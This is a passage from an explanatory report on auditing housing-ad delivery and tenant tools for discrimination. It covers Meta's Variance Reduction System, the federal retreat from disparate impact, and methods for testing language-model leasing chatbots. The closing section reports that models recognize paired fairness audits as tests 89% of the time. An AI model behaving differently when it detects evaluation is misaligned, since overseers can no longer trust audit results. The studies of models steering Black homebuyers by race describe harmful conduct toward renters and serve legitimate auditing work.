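This estimate looks circular because it assumes that the VRS works in order to test whether it works. The researchers also checked it another way. They uploaded each group's names separately, and Meta's estimates of how many it had matched to accounts implied an audience that was 43% Black and 45% men. These figures agree with the first estimate, so the baseline is unlikely to have created the result.

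| | Race (18 pairs) | Sex (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the VRS | Variance above 10% in all 18 | Variance below 5% in 15 |
| With the VRS | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 | Further reductions in some pairs |

The hair ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the label, but with the label it was 43% to 44% Black on all three lists. The VRS can raise or lower a group's share of impressions, and here it lowered Black users' share. It would do the same for an apartment ad if Black users made up a larger share of the people who saw it than of its eligible audience.

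The results for race are strong evidence that the VRS affects live ads, which no calculation with Meta's totals could have established. But they don't verify Meta's coverage figures, because the researchers chose ads that were likely to skew, measured only two racial groups, and used similar audiences and budgets for all their ads. Real landlords' ads vary much more.

### Fewer people for the same money

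Across the 36 pairs, Imana and colleagues found that turning on the VRS reduced the average number of people who saw an ad by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because the same budget reached fewer people.

The increase may come from how the VRS changes bids. The extra auctions it wins in an underserved group tend to be more expensive, and it gives up some cheaper impressions in the other group. Meta's automated bidding makes these adjustments for the advertiser, who never learns what they cost.

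The VRS can be justified despite its higher cost, since fair housing law often forbids the cheapest way of doing business and someone has to pay the difference. But Meta's system created the skew that the VRS corrects, and the experiments suggest that advertisers are paying for the correction. If landlords don't increase their budgets, fewer apartment hunters will see their ads. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it sets prices for these ads.

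The six pairs for the hair ad also showed signs of leveling down. In four of them, both groups saw the ad less often with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. However, three of the four were tests of sex, where the skew was usually already small, so the evidence that the VRS levels down by race is limited. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men in this part of the study, which they said did not affect their conclusions.

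Imana and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- **Different audiences.** They showed the two copies of an ad to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other. One copy might therefore have faced stiffer competition from other advertisers. Repeating the test on three random audiences reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.
- **An estimated baseline.** Their estimate of the eligible ratio can't account for Meta's privacy noise, its errors in estimating race, or the variance that the settlement allows.
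- **No swapped regions.** They inferred race from location but did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed, which would have doubled the cost.

The housing label might also change delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS. That could explain part of the higher cost, but it is a less plausible explanation for why ads with opposite expected skews reached such similar audiences. The paper includes no reply from Meta. Meta has run its own trials of this kind, and it could settle much of the argument by publishing reach and cost for similar housing ads with and without the VRS.

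### Job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. To see whether it worked as well for those ads, Imana and colleagues reran the hair ad with an employment label and with a credit label.

| Label on the hair ad | Share of the audience who were Black |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 65% |
| Employment or credit | 55% to 60% |
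| Housing | 43% to 44% |

The employment and credit versions remained above the 10% variance threshold, and their results were much closer to the unlabeled ad's than to the housing ad's. The researchers concluded that Meta applies looser standards where it has no legal obligation. The evidence comes from one ad tested on three audiences, and an ad for a hair product is a poor substitute for a job ad. Still, the same ad and method produced a large correction with the housing label, so Meta ought to explain why the other labels had so little effect. It has not published targets for employment or credit ads that anyone could hold it to.

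### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler way to balance an audience. They divided $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign using the VRS. They ran this comparison 36 times with the same six ads.

Splitting the budget reached more people in the vast majority of comparisons, for Black users, white users, men and women alike, so it also cost less per person. Anyone can understand how splitting works, whereas an advertiser can't see what the VRS has done to a campaign. The researchers say that other academics had tested a more sophisticated version of budget splitting before the settlement.

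The result undermines any claim that fairer delivery must cost as much as it does under the VRS, but it doesn't show that Meta should switch. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach, and the settlement's target is the makeup of the eligible audience, not an equal split. Meta would have to adjust each group's budget as the ad ran, which might use up some of the savings.

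Landlords could not do this themselves, because they don't know the race of Meta's users and the settlement stops them from targeting housing ads by race or sex. Meta could do it for them with its existing race estimates, as Imana and colleagues propose, but it would have to sort people by estimated race before deciding which campaign could reach them. Meta designed the VRS to avoid giving its bidding model anyone's race, and a court might be less willing to accept a system that used race so directly. The researchers tested the cost of splitting budgets but did not resolve the legal question.

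### Combining the two checks

| Possible problem | Could Guidehouse find it? | Could Imana and colleagues find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's totals don't match its own table | Yes | No |
| Meta's audience samples are too small | Yes, with Meta's help | No |
| Meta leaves housing ads out of the count | Only if Meta discloses it | No |
| Too few real housing ads meet the threshold | Yes, if Meta's counts are right | No |
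| The VRS has little effect on live ads | No | Yes |
| Ads reach fewer people or cost more | No | Yes |
| The VRS is weaker for job and credit ads | No | Yes |
| Meta miscounts who sees the ads | No | No |

The last and most serious problem is that both checks depend on Meta to count impressions. The researchers used the reports Meta gives advertisers, and the reviewer used the table Meta prepared for the settlement.

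Imana and colleagues suggest adding test ads to the official review. A reviewer could buy ads without telling Meta, label them as housing, and wait for the next compliance table. The reviewer could then ask Meta to identify the rows for those ads and compare them with the advertiser reports. A mistake would go unnoticed only if Meta made it in both places, and false figures in the advertiser reports could also mislead Meta's paying customers.

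Privacy noise would make any single comparison unreliable, and Imana and colleagues warn that Meta could blame the noise for a discrepancy. Auditors can solve this by buying more ads and averaging the results. If the noise typically moves a group's share by three percentage points, the typical error in the average of 100 ads would be 0.3 points, which is too small to explain a consistent gap of two points.

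The same ads could show how well Meta estimates race. If a reviewer aimed a golf ad only at people whom North Carolina's voter file lists as Black, Meta's table should show almost no impressions for white users. If it showed a fifth of the impressions going to white users, the reviewer would have measured an error that invented data could not reveal. At the researchers' budget of $20 an ad, 100 test ads would cost $2,000.

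## Keeping enforcement going after the settlement

Court oversight of Meta's housing ads was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 announcement of the targets. It is unclear whether the judge extended that date or Meta still runs the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The Justice Department's page on the case dates from January 2025, and a web search found no later announcement on either question.

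If oversight ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet a coverage target or satisfy a reviewer, and it can add targeting options for housing ads without asking the government. It still has to obey the Fair Housing Act (FHA).

Meta has some reason to keep the VRS, since dropping it could invite another lawsuit, but the system makes ads more expensive, so Meta also has a reason to weaken it. Imana and colleagues tested job and credit ads, for which Meta had promised no targets, and found that the VRS corrected much less of their skew. This is the best clue to what Meta does without an obligation.

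Researchers could check whether the VRS still works on housing ads by rerunning the hair product ad from that study, with and without the housing label, on three audiences. The six ads would cost $120 at $20 each. If the labeled and unlabeled ads reached similarly skewed audiences, the VRS would probably be off or much weaker. However, Meta changed its reporting regions five days before oversight was due to end, so the new results can't be cleanly compared with the earlier ones.

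Only the Justice Department could enforce the Meta settlement, and federal policy turned against disparate impact claims 14 months before the settlement was due to end. SafeRent's settlement is less exposed to such a change because the tenants' lawyers can take the company back to court. Its five-year limits on scoring should last until about March 2030.

### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." According to HUD's summary, he reasoned that the law guarantees equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes, and that disparate impact liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ. He told agencies to review their regulations and consider amending or repealing those that imposed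 it.

HUD sent a draft rule on disparate impact for White House review that August, according to a court filing quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). On September 16, before HUD had published any rule, its fair housing office announced that it would prioritize cases with strong evidence of intentional discrimination. Calkins and Walz report in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* that HUD described disparate impact theories as "novel or tenuous." HUD staff must now write a memo justifying each case and have senior officials review it before filing.

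The next day HUD withdrew a batch of guidance, including its 2024 notices on how housing providers should avoid discrimination when they use AI and algorithms in digital advertising and background screening. HUD also withdrew 2022 guidance that told landlords to consider the nature, severity and age of an applicant's offense instead of rejecting everyone with a record. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2026), adds that HUD removed a 2016 document on proving disparate impact after the *Inclusive Communities* decision.

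In November, HUD Secretary Scott Turner wrote to public housing authorities and owners about criminal screening. According to Calkins and Walz, these landlords must turn away several groups, including lifetime registered sex offenders and people evicted for drug-related activity within the past three years. The letter gives them more reason to run background checks, two months after HUD withdrew its advice on running the checks fairly.

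In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The change had little direct effect on housing algorithms, because the suits against Meta and CoreLogic relied on the FHA. Private plaintiffs had also been unable to bring disparate impact claims under Title VI since the Supreme Court's 2001 ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval*.

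On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed deleting its FHA disparate impact regulation, which contains the three-step test. In August, it published a supplement proposing similar changes to its Title VI regulations and reopened the comment period for 60 days. The January proposal does not appear to have become final. Husch Blackwell's *FTC abandons disparate impact and unfair discrimination enforcement*, a law firm's summary, describes it as "still-pending" and gives October 9 as the comment deadline. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has already eliminated the equivalent "effects test" for lending, through a rule that took effect on July 21.

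### The argument over the regulation

HUD's main argument in January was that courts should interpret the FHA. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD reasons that its regulation therefore carries no special weight, and adds that the regulation no longer reflects current case law.

The CoreLogic appeal gives this argument some support. The Second Circuit applied HUD's three-step test five weeks after HUD proposed deleting it, but the causation rule that decided the case came from the Supreme Court. The judges would probably have reached the same result without the regulation.

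HUD's claim that its rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed is much weaker, because the first of the three steps requires the plaintiff to prove causation. Carmen Arroyo lost her case at that step.

HUD's more serious objection, in the August supplement, is that disparate impact liability pushes organizations into the racial balancing that the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause forbids. An organization may not know that its policy has a disparate impact until it investigates. To protect itself, it has to measure results by race, and then it may be tempted to adjust them by race.

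HUD made this argument about Title VI, which the Supreme Court has read as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court held that the FHA is not limited to intentional discrimination, and Justice Kennedy addressed the same concern through his causation requirement.

Still, HUD's objection could easily apply to the VRS, which adjusts bids to bring each racial group's share of impressions closer to a target. HUD also complains that the usual racial categories are arbitrary, and the VRS puts everyone who isn't Black, Hispanic or white into a single group. Officials who hold these views seem unlikely to ask a judge to extend the VRS.

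The California Civil Rights Department (2026), which enforces the state's fair housing law, told HUD that enforcers use disparate impact claims against restrictive zoning, English-only policies, criminal record bans, unfair lending and occupancy limits. It quoted Justice Kennedy's view that such claims can counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that are hard to prove as intentional discrimination. NCLC argued that HUD was following a presidential order and that the law had not changed. That argument omits *Loper Bright*, which reduced the regulation's authority but did not require HUD to delete the regulation.

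Lehman warns that deleting HUD's regulation would make disparate impact litigation more complex. The parties would likely dispute who must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The regulation settled that question for the appeals court in the Texas case behind *Inclusive Communities*, and without it courts could disagree again. The answer would matter a great deal in a case about a secret score, because plaintiffs usually can't test an alternative themselves.

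HUD can't change the FHA, so disparate impact claims will survive unless Congress amends the Act or the Supreme Court overrules *Inclusive Communities*. Calkins and Walz, who defend landlords, expect private plaintiffs to keep bringing these claims, but think HUD and the Justice Department are "extremely unlikely" to start new ones. The government could still sue over intentional discrimination, which it also alleged against Meta in 2022.

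### Which groups can sue

A private plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. If federal agencies stop bringing disparate impact cases, enforcement will depend on people and organizations that have to meet this requirement.

In February 2026, the Second Circuit held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center lacked standing. The court contrasted the Center with the counseling group in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, the 1982 case that had let fair housing organizations sue. The Supreme Court has compared the false information that group received to defective goods sold to a retailer.

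The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping people it suspected had lost housing because of CrimSAFE, and teaching the public about criminal record screening. The judges classified this work as advocacy and information, and treated the spending as the Center's own choice.

This distinction is debatable, because helping rejected applicants is a lot like counseling them. But the Center had built its case on an older theory, that a group is injured when a defendant frustrates its mission and makes it divert resources. The Second Circuit had accepted that theory as recently as 2020, before the Supreme Court rejected it in 2024. The Center's lawyers also acknowledged that any further evidence would have concerned only its frustrated mission and diverted resources. A group that places tenants in apartments and can show that a screening tool turned its clients away would have a better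 claim.

The judges refused to let the Center withdraw because doing so after briefing and oral argument would save neither time nor money. They also cited other courts' view that parties should not be able to shape precedent by abandoning an appeal late. Their ruling now binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

*Havens* also let a Black tester sue after staff falsely told her that no apartments were available. Individual testers can still rely on that part of the decision, but it is hard to apply to software because it concerns false statements. CrimSAFE gave WinnResidential accurate information about Mikhail Arroyo, and ad platforms usually tell excluded people nothing.

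### Suing over an unseen ad

Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman in Washington, D.C., was looking for an apartment in 2018 and early 2019. Several property managers were advertising apartments on Facebook to people aged 50 or younger, so she never saw the ads. The FHA does not cover age discrimination, and she sued the managers under local civil rights and consumer laws. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case for lack of standing in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025).

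Opiotennione argued that the managers had denied her an equal chance to receive the ads. The judges answered that this was true of everyone over 50, and that the discrimination had not affected her personally. She had looked for the managers' apartments only by scrolling through her feed. She had not asked the managers for anything, and she could have found the same apartments on their websites.

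The court also thought it speculative that she would have seen the ads without the age limit. The managers had used other targeting criteria, and Facebook's delivery algorithm determined which eligible users received each ad. An outsider can almost never prove whether that algorithm would have shown an ad to a particular person. The same uncertainty would be a serious obstacle for someone claiming that delivery itself was discriminatory.

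The judges had reason to worry about a rule that would let anyone outside an ad's target group sue, but their approach leaves few possible plaintiffs when exclusion works perfectly. Facebook lets users click on an ad to learn why they received it, but offers no similar explanation for ads they didn't receive.

The Fourth Circuit distinguished Rosemarie Vargas's suit against Facebook from the case before it because Vargas had actively searched for housing and compared her results with a white friend's. In *Rosemarie Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that she had alleged a concrete injury, the loss of truthful information and housing opportunities. She therefore had standing to sue, though she would lose on the merits if she could not prove that Facebook had kept paid ads from her.

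It would therefore help future plaintiffs to search actively, save the results and have someone else run the same search at the same time. This would work for listings that people can search, but it would help little with ads in a feed, where the platform chooses what to show and users make no request that it could refuse.

### State law and local courts

State and local fair housing laws typically allow disparate impact claims, according to Calkins and Walz, and changes at HUD don't repeal those laws. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules on December 15, 2025, days after the Justice Department issued its Title VI rule. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* explains that New Jersey's rules put existing state case law into regulations and cover housing, employment, lending, contracting and businesses open to the public.

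Other states have done less. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group, lists Illinois and New Jersey as states that preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, while an effort in Delaware stalled.

State attorneys general have also acted together. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations* (2026), a coalition of 24 attorneys general opposed HUD's proposal in February. On September 17, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them. The National Fair Housing Alliance, or NFHA (2026), welcomed the guidance, which covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. The guidance states an intention, so its value will depend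 on the cases that follow.

These states depend partly on HUD, which helps pay for state and local agencies that enforce fair housing law. To qualify, an agency needs HUD to certify that its law is substantially equivalent to the FHA. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD in March 2026 over guidance that they allege threatens those certifications, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD’s fair housing policy* (2026). They also allege that the guidance bars agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims even where state law expressly allows them, the National Law Review reports. If HUD prevails, a state that keeps disparate impact in its law could lose federal money for enforcing that law.

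A suit against Meta in the District of Columbia suggests a way around the federal rules on standing. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued in February 2025, alleging that Meta disproportionately steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Imana and colleagues had measured this pattern the year before. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as one of the few cases solely about ad delivery.

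On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court let all of *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* proceed. The District's consumer protection law allows a public interest organization to sue on behalf of a group of consumers if it has a close enough connection to their interests. The Center named Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District as that group, and Williams held that this was enough. The Center did not have to show that Meta had injured it.

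Opiotennione had invoked the same consumer law and the District's Human Rights Act. But she sued as an individual and in federal court, where the constitutional test for standing applied. So the choice of court and plaintiff can matter as much as the choice of law.

One of the Equal Rights Center's two claims is that Meta's delivery algorithm denies Black users equal enjoyment of a service, in violation of the Human Rights Act. Meta objected that the Center had shown neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams found it sufficient at this stage that the Center had identified the use of the algorithm as a practice and connected it to a racial disparity.

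The other claim is that Meta misled users by saying it chooses ads for their relevance and value, when it steers some ads partly by race. Under the District's law, the Center doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived. This approach could be useful elsewhere because it tests a company's public description of its algorithm against what the algorithm does.

Meta also invoked Section 230, but Williams held that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not from what the colleges wrote in their ads. She rejected the idea that Meta was immune simply because there would have been nothing to steer without those ads.

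The ruling concerned college ads and came before any evidence was heard, so it doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. A housing group could try the same approach in the District, but many states may not let an organization sue on consumers' behalf as easily. A local case can still have wider effects, as with SafeRent's settlement, which set nationwide limits.

### The missing complaint figures

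The effects of the change in federal policy are getting harder to see. HUD and the Justice Department refused to supply their complaint data for NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), their first refusal since the annual series began in 1996. HUD also withheld the figures for the state and local agencies it helps fund. NFHA recovered the Justice Department's cases from the department's website, but had no substitute for HUD's data or the agencies' figures.

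The remaining sources, private fair housing groups and the Justice Department, handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down 13% from 24,001 in 2024. More than 55% concerned disability. The drop doesn't show that discrimination declined, because the groups may have had fewer people to take complaints. NFHA reports that federal attempts to cut off funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. NFHA represents those groups and has an interest in the dispute, but its account is plausible.

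Complaint counts have always been a poor guide to ad delivery, because people rarely complain about ads they didn't see. They are more useful for tenant screening, where applicants know that a landlord rejected them. HUD had 500 active and 585 closed Title VI investigations and compliance reviews between 2023 and 2025, but it acknowledges that it doesn't track how many were solely about disparate impact, so it can't say how many such cases its new policy would rule out.

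## Running the same tests on language models

Leasing chatbots are easier to test than ad feeds or screening reports, because anyone can type in a question and save the answer. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that testers can do this remotely, quickly and anonymously. Outside testing worked well on one chatbot that gave preprogrammed answers, but large language models compose a new answer each time, so testing them takes many more trials and more careful scoring.

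### The Harbor Group chatbot

Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, wanted to rent an apartment in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb. The automated leasing assistant on the property manager's website told her it would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing nonprofit in nearby Evanston.

The manager was Harbor Group Management, and a company called PERQ had supplied the chatbot. Open Communities spent more than six months checking Harbor's other buildings and says its investigation covered more than 100 properties (Open Communities, 2024). WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reports more than 100 automated replies turning people away. The testers hardly needed statistics because the answers were preprogrammed, so one refusal was good evidence of what the next voucher holder would read.

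The FHA doesn't cover vouchers, so the lawsuit, filed in September 2023, tied the refusals to race. According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), Black people made up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois and 85% in the Chicago area. The complaint, as quoted in The Daily Northwestern (2023), alleges that the companies "intentionally" used the chatbot to communicate a blanket ban on vouchers.

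The companies settled in January 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Evanston Now describes the main terms:

- Harbor agreed not to deny voucher holders housing solely because of their source of income. For two years it would report voucher applications and denials to Open Communities, in Illinois and seven other states.
- PERQ agreed not to give any client a chatbot that violates the FHA by automatically turning away voucher holders.
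- Open Communities would help both companies write the chatbot's answers about vouchers.

Open Communities, which had sued, therefore became the monitor, whereas Meta had proposed and paid its own reviewer. Open Communities had more reason to look for violations, but the reports could easily miss the original problem, because someone a chatbot discourages from applying appears in neither the applications nor the denials. To catch that, Open Communities would have had to keep testing the chatbot. PERQ's promise may matter more in the long run, because it covers landlords who had no part in the case.

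National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) described a similar problem in its complaint against Tenant Turner, whose software schedules apartment viewings. The Alliance and two other groups ran more than 50 tests between late 2021 and 2023. They alleged that the software refused to book viewings for voucher holders whenever a landlord had ruled out vouchers, even where local law prohibited this.

### Asking a model where to live

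Real estate agents violate the FHA if they steer buyers toward or away from neighborhoods because of race. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) looked for this steering in GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The study used 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in ten large US cities, varying details such as race, sexuality, family status and source of income.

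GPT-4 steered users by race, directing minority users toward neighborhoods with fewer opportunities. It also showed what the researchers called "default whiteness." In an earlier round of 1,152 prompts, people who mentioned no race got advice similar to the advice white people got (People of Color in Tech, 2024).

Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended the test to seven models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. The prompt told the model to act as a real estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes to a homebuyer moving from out of state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. A second version added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools. A third also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities. The researchers ran each combination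 20 times in each of four cities, for 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in total.

They then calculated the correlation between a ZIP code's share of Black residents and how often a model recommended it to Black buyers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more Black residents a ZIP code had, the more often the model suggested it. The significant results were:

| City | Race only | Race and preferences | Race, preferences and inferred priorities |
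|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Grok 0.52 | Claude 0.55, GPT-4o 0.46 | Gemini 0.47, Claude 0.45 |
| Houston | Claude 0.55 | Llama −0.24, Grok −0.41 | None |
| Los Angeles | Mistral 0.90, GPT-4o 0.60, Claude 0.57 | Gemini 0.58, Claude 0.42 | Gemini 0.59, Claude 0.36 |
| New York | Llama 0.37 | Mistral 0.39, Claude 0.38 | Claude 0.45 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A model that sent everyone to mostly white areas would get a high score for white buyers without treating anyone differently. Across all three races, the study lists 63 significant results out of a possible 252. Chance would produce about 13, so it could explain some of the results but not the whole pattern.

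A direct comparison from Chicago is more convincing. GPT-4o and Claude recommended majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, often with low opportunity scores, to Black families who wanted good schools and parks. They recommended mainly the North Side to other families with the same wishes.

Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, tested three newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Lo invented 150 New York renters, each with a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. The models chose five apartments for each renter from a list of 120 real ones. Each request had four versions, which were identical except that one gave no name, one gave a white-sounding name, one gave a Black-sounding name, and one gave a neutral name and a sentence about having a voucher.

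Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, Claude chose apartments for voucher holders that were $27.60 a month cheaper relative to the best available, a difference that doesn't seem harmful. Lo warns that the main test could have missed differences below about $350 a month, but the reported significance levels imply a margin of error closer to $30.

The two studies are compatible. Samad and colleagues stated the buyer's race and let the models choose any ZIP code, while Lo mostly used names and gave the models a fixed list of apartments. Lo didn't run an open-ended version, so it's unclear whether newer models steer less or the fixed list limited how much they could.

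### Judging tenants and writing ads

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) studied how models judge prospective tenants by dialect. They put 260 statements into four varieties of English and calculated how likely ten models were to follow each statement with various positive or negative adjectives. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English.

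This method can detect a bias that never appears in the text a landlord reads. But it requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it doesn't show that a model would reject anyone.

There is less evidence on ads that models write. National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) outlined a study in which models describe real properties while researchers gradually add information about the neighborhood's racial makeup or the buyer's race.

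### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a leasing chatbot refers 50% of white renters to an agent for a viewing, but only 45% of Black renters. Testers send it pairs of messages that differ only in the renter's name. The number of pairs they need is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two referral rates. The 1.96 is the usual significance cutoff, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The test needs about 1,560 pairs, or 3,120 conversations.

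The formula treats the two answers in a pair as unrelated, but a chatbot will often give both renters the same answer, which makes the gap easier to detect. If the chatbot refers only the white renter in 10% of pairs, only the Black renter in 5%, and treats them alike in the other 85%, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the gap.

Detecting smaller gaps requires much larger samples. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications and found gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points in favor of applicants with names associated with Black Americans.

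Rare harms are even harder to detect and compare. Suppose that once in 10,000 conversations, a chatbot tells a parent that children aren't welcome in a building. This would happen about 100 times in a million conversations, but testers would need 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. To show that such a harm happens to one group twice as often as another, at rates of 2 and 1 in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 pairs, 150 times as many as for the five-point gap.

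| Goal | Conversations | Cost at $0.001 each | Cost at $0.045 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap between 45% and 50% | 3,120 | $3 | $140 |
| See a 1-in-10,000 harm at least once | 30,000 | $30 | $1,350 |
| Detect a gap between 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 470,000 | $470 | $21,150 |

The prices are what Lo paid per request for the cheapest and most expensive models. A conversation with several messages would cost more.

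Better sampling might reduce these numbers. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Hartmann and colleagues that reached a target accuracy with up to 40 times fewer requests than a standard method, but testers would have to confirm that this works for very rare events. Testers can also look for prompts that are especially likely to cause the harm, which finds examples faster but doesn't measure how often ordinary renters encounter the harm.

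### Scoring answers in words

Researchers could compare Facebook's counts of who saw each ad, but people testing a chatbot first have to decide whether a remark like "you might feel more at home in Queens" counts as steering.

One solution is to restrict the answers. Samad and colleagues asked for ZIP codes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reused the GPT-4 study's housing task on 17 models, but made them choose from 20 neighborhoods per city. A program can score such answers almost for free, but the test is less realistic because it no longer captures a discouraging tone or unwanted advice.

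Jung and colleagues also tried a test that is even easier to run, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure racism. A model's score did not predict whether it would recommend better neighborhoods to white users, so testers can't replace the housing task with such a questionnaire.

If testers want to keep free text, a second model can score it while people check a sample. If two people each read the same 500 answers at a minute per answer, they would spend about 17 hours in total. This is practical for common harms. But if the scoring model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the 470,000 conversations in the table would produce about 4,700 false alarms and only 70 real cases. One person would need about 80 hours to read all the flagged answers.

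Testers should also score explanations, since two applicants can get the same decision for different reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, compares the reasons models give for denying matched applicants and checks them against the codes real lenders use.

Unusable answers can distort the comparison too. The cheapest model Lo tested failed to give a usable answer to 4.74% of requests without a name, but only 2.37% of those with a Black-sounding name. An analyst can check whether such gaps hide a large disparity by filling them with the most extreme plausible values, which takes only the analyst's time. Lo did this and found that the gaps could not have hidden one.

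### Wording and order

Small changes to a prompt can alter the result. In Houston, Claude steered Black buyers when the prompt gave only their race, but the steering was not significant once the prompt included their preferences. Jung and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options changed many of the models' questionnaire answers.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) measured a similar effect in current models from five developers, using hiring, lending and medical triage tasks. When the models ranked four candidates, those listed first came out 0.11 places higher. This effect was at least comparable to any effect of race or sex in the same rankings.

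Testers can address this by writing several versions of the prompt in advance, using every version for both groups, and rotating the order of the options. With five versions, 1,560 pairs in total are still enough for an average result, but a separate result for each version would take 7,800.

The test must also use the same applications for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran initially found a gap of 0.32 against Black names with one new wording, but it shrank to 0.01 when they compared identical applications.

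### Chance and silent updates

Elizabeth Delmelle, a professor of city planning, asked ChatGPT whether Kensington, a Philadelphia neighborhood, was a good place to raise her children. It advised against most of the area. When she said she was asking for a Black family, it called Kensington a fine option, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. A model can give different answers to the same question, so one conversation can't prove that race caused the change.

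Repeating each prompt helps, but the repeats are not independent evidence. Lo made 6,840 requests in the main test and still treated the sample size as 150, the number of invented renters. If testers ran each scenario ten times and the results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, they would need 2.8 times as many pairs (1 + 9 × 0.2) as they would with independent results, which raises 1,560 to about 4,400. Writing more scenarios takes longer but uses fewer requests.

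A developer can also update a model without telling its users. Lo dealt with this by requesting fixed versions and recording the date of every call. Someone testing a landlord's website can't choose the version but can send both messages in a pair at the same time, so that an update is unlikely to happen between them.

Testers can also repeat a fixed set of prompts every week. At Lo's highest price, 200 pairs would cost $18. With that many pairs, testers can reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more, so the weekly test is useful mainly for deciding when to repeat the full audit.

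### Instructions the tester can't see

A company that deploys a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and even one instruction can substantially change how a model treats applicants of different races. In a mortgage experiment by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025) reported that simple changes to the prompt also reduced racial disparities across several generations of models.

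A landlord's instructions could just as easily make a model's behavior worse. A model might pass every test on the developer's own service, then turn away voucher holders because a landlord told it to. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that chatbots other companies build with the model would pass them too.

Testing the live chatbot solves this problem, but testers can't control which version they get and may not be able to tell which part of the system caused a bad answer. Live testing is also slow. Looking for a five-point gap at each of 100 buildings with different instructions would take 312,000 conversations. If the landlord or developer hands over the system prompts, testers can run the same pairs on copies of the chatbot much faster. Without cooperation, they would probably need a lawsuit to get the prompts.

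### When a model recognizes the test

A language model can often identify a paired test, a problem researchers had little reason to worry about with Facebook's ad auction. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names that suggested different races, then asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

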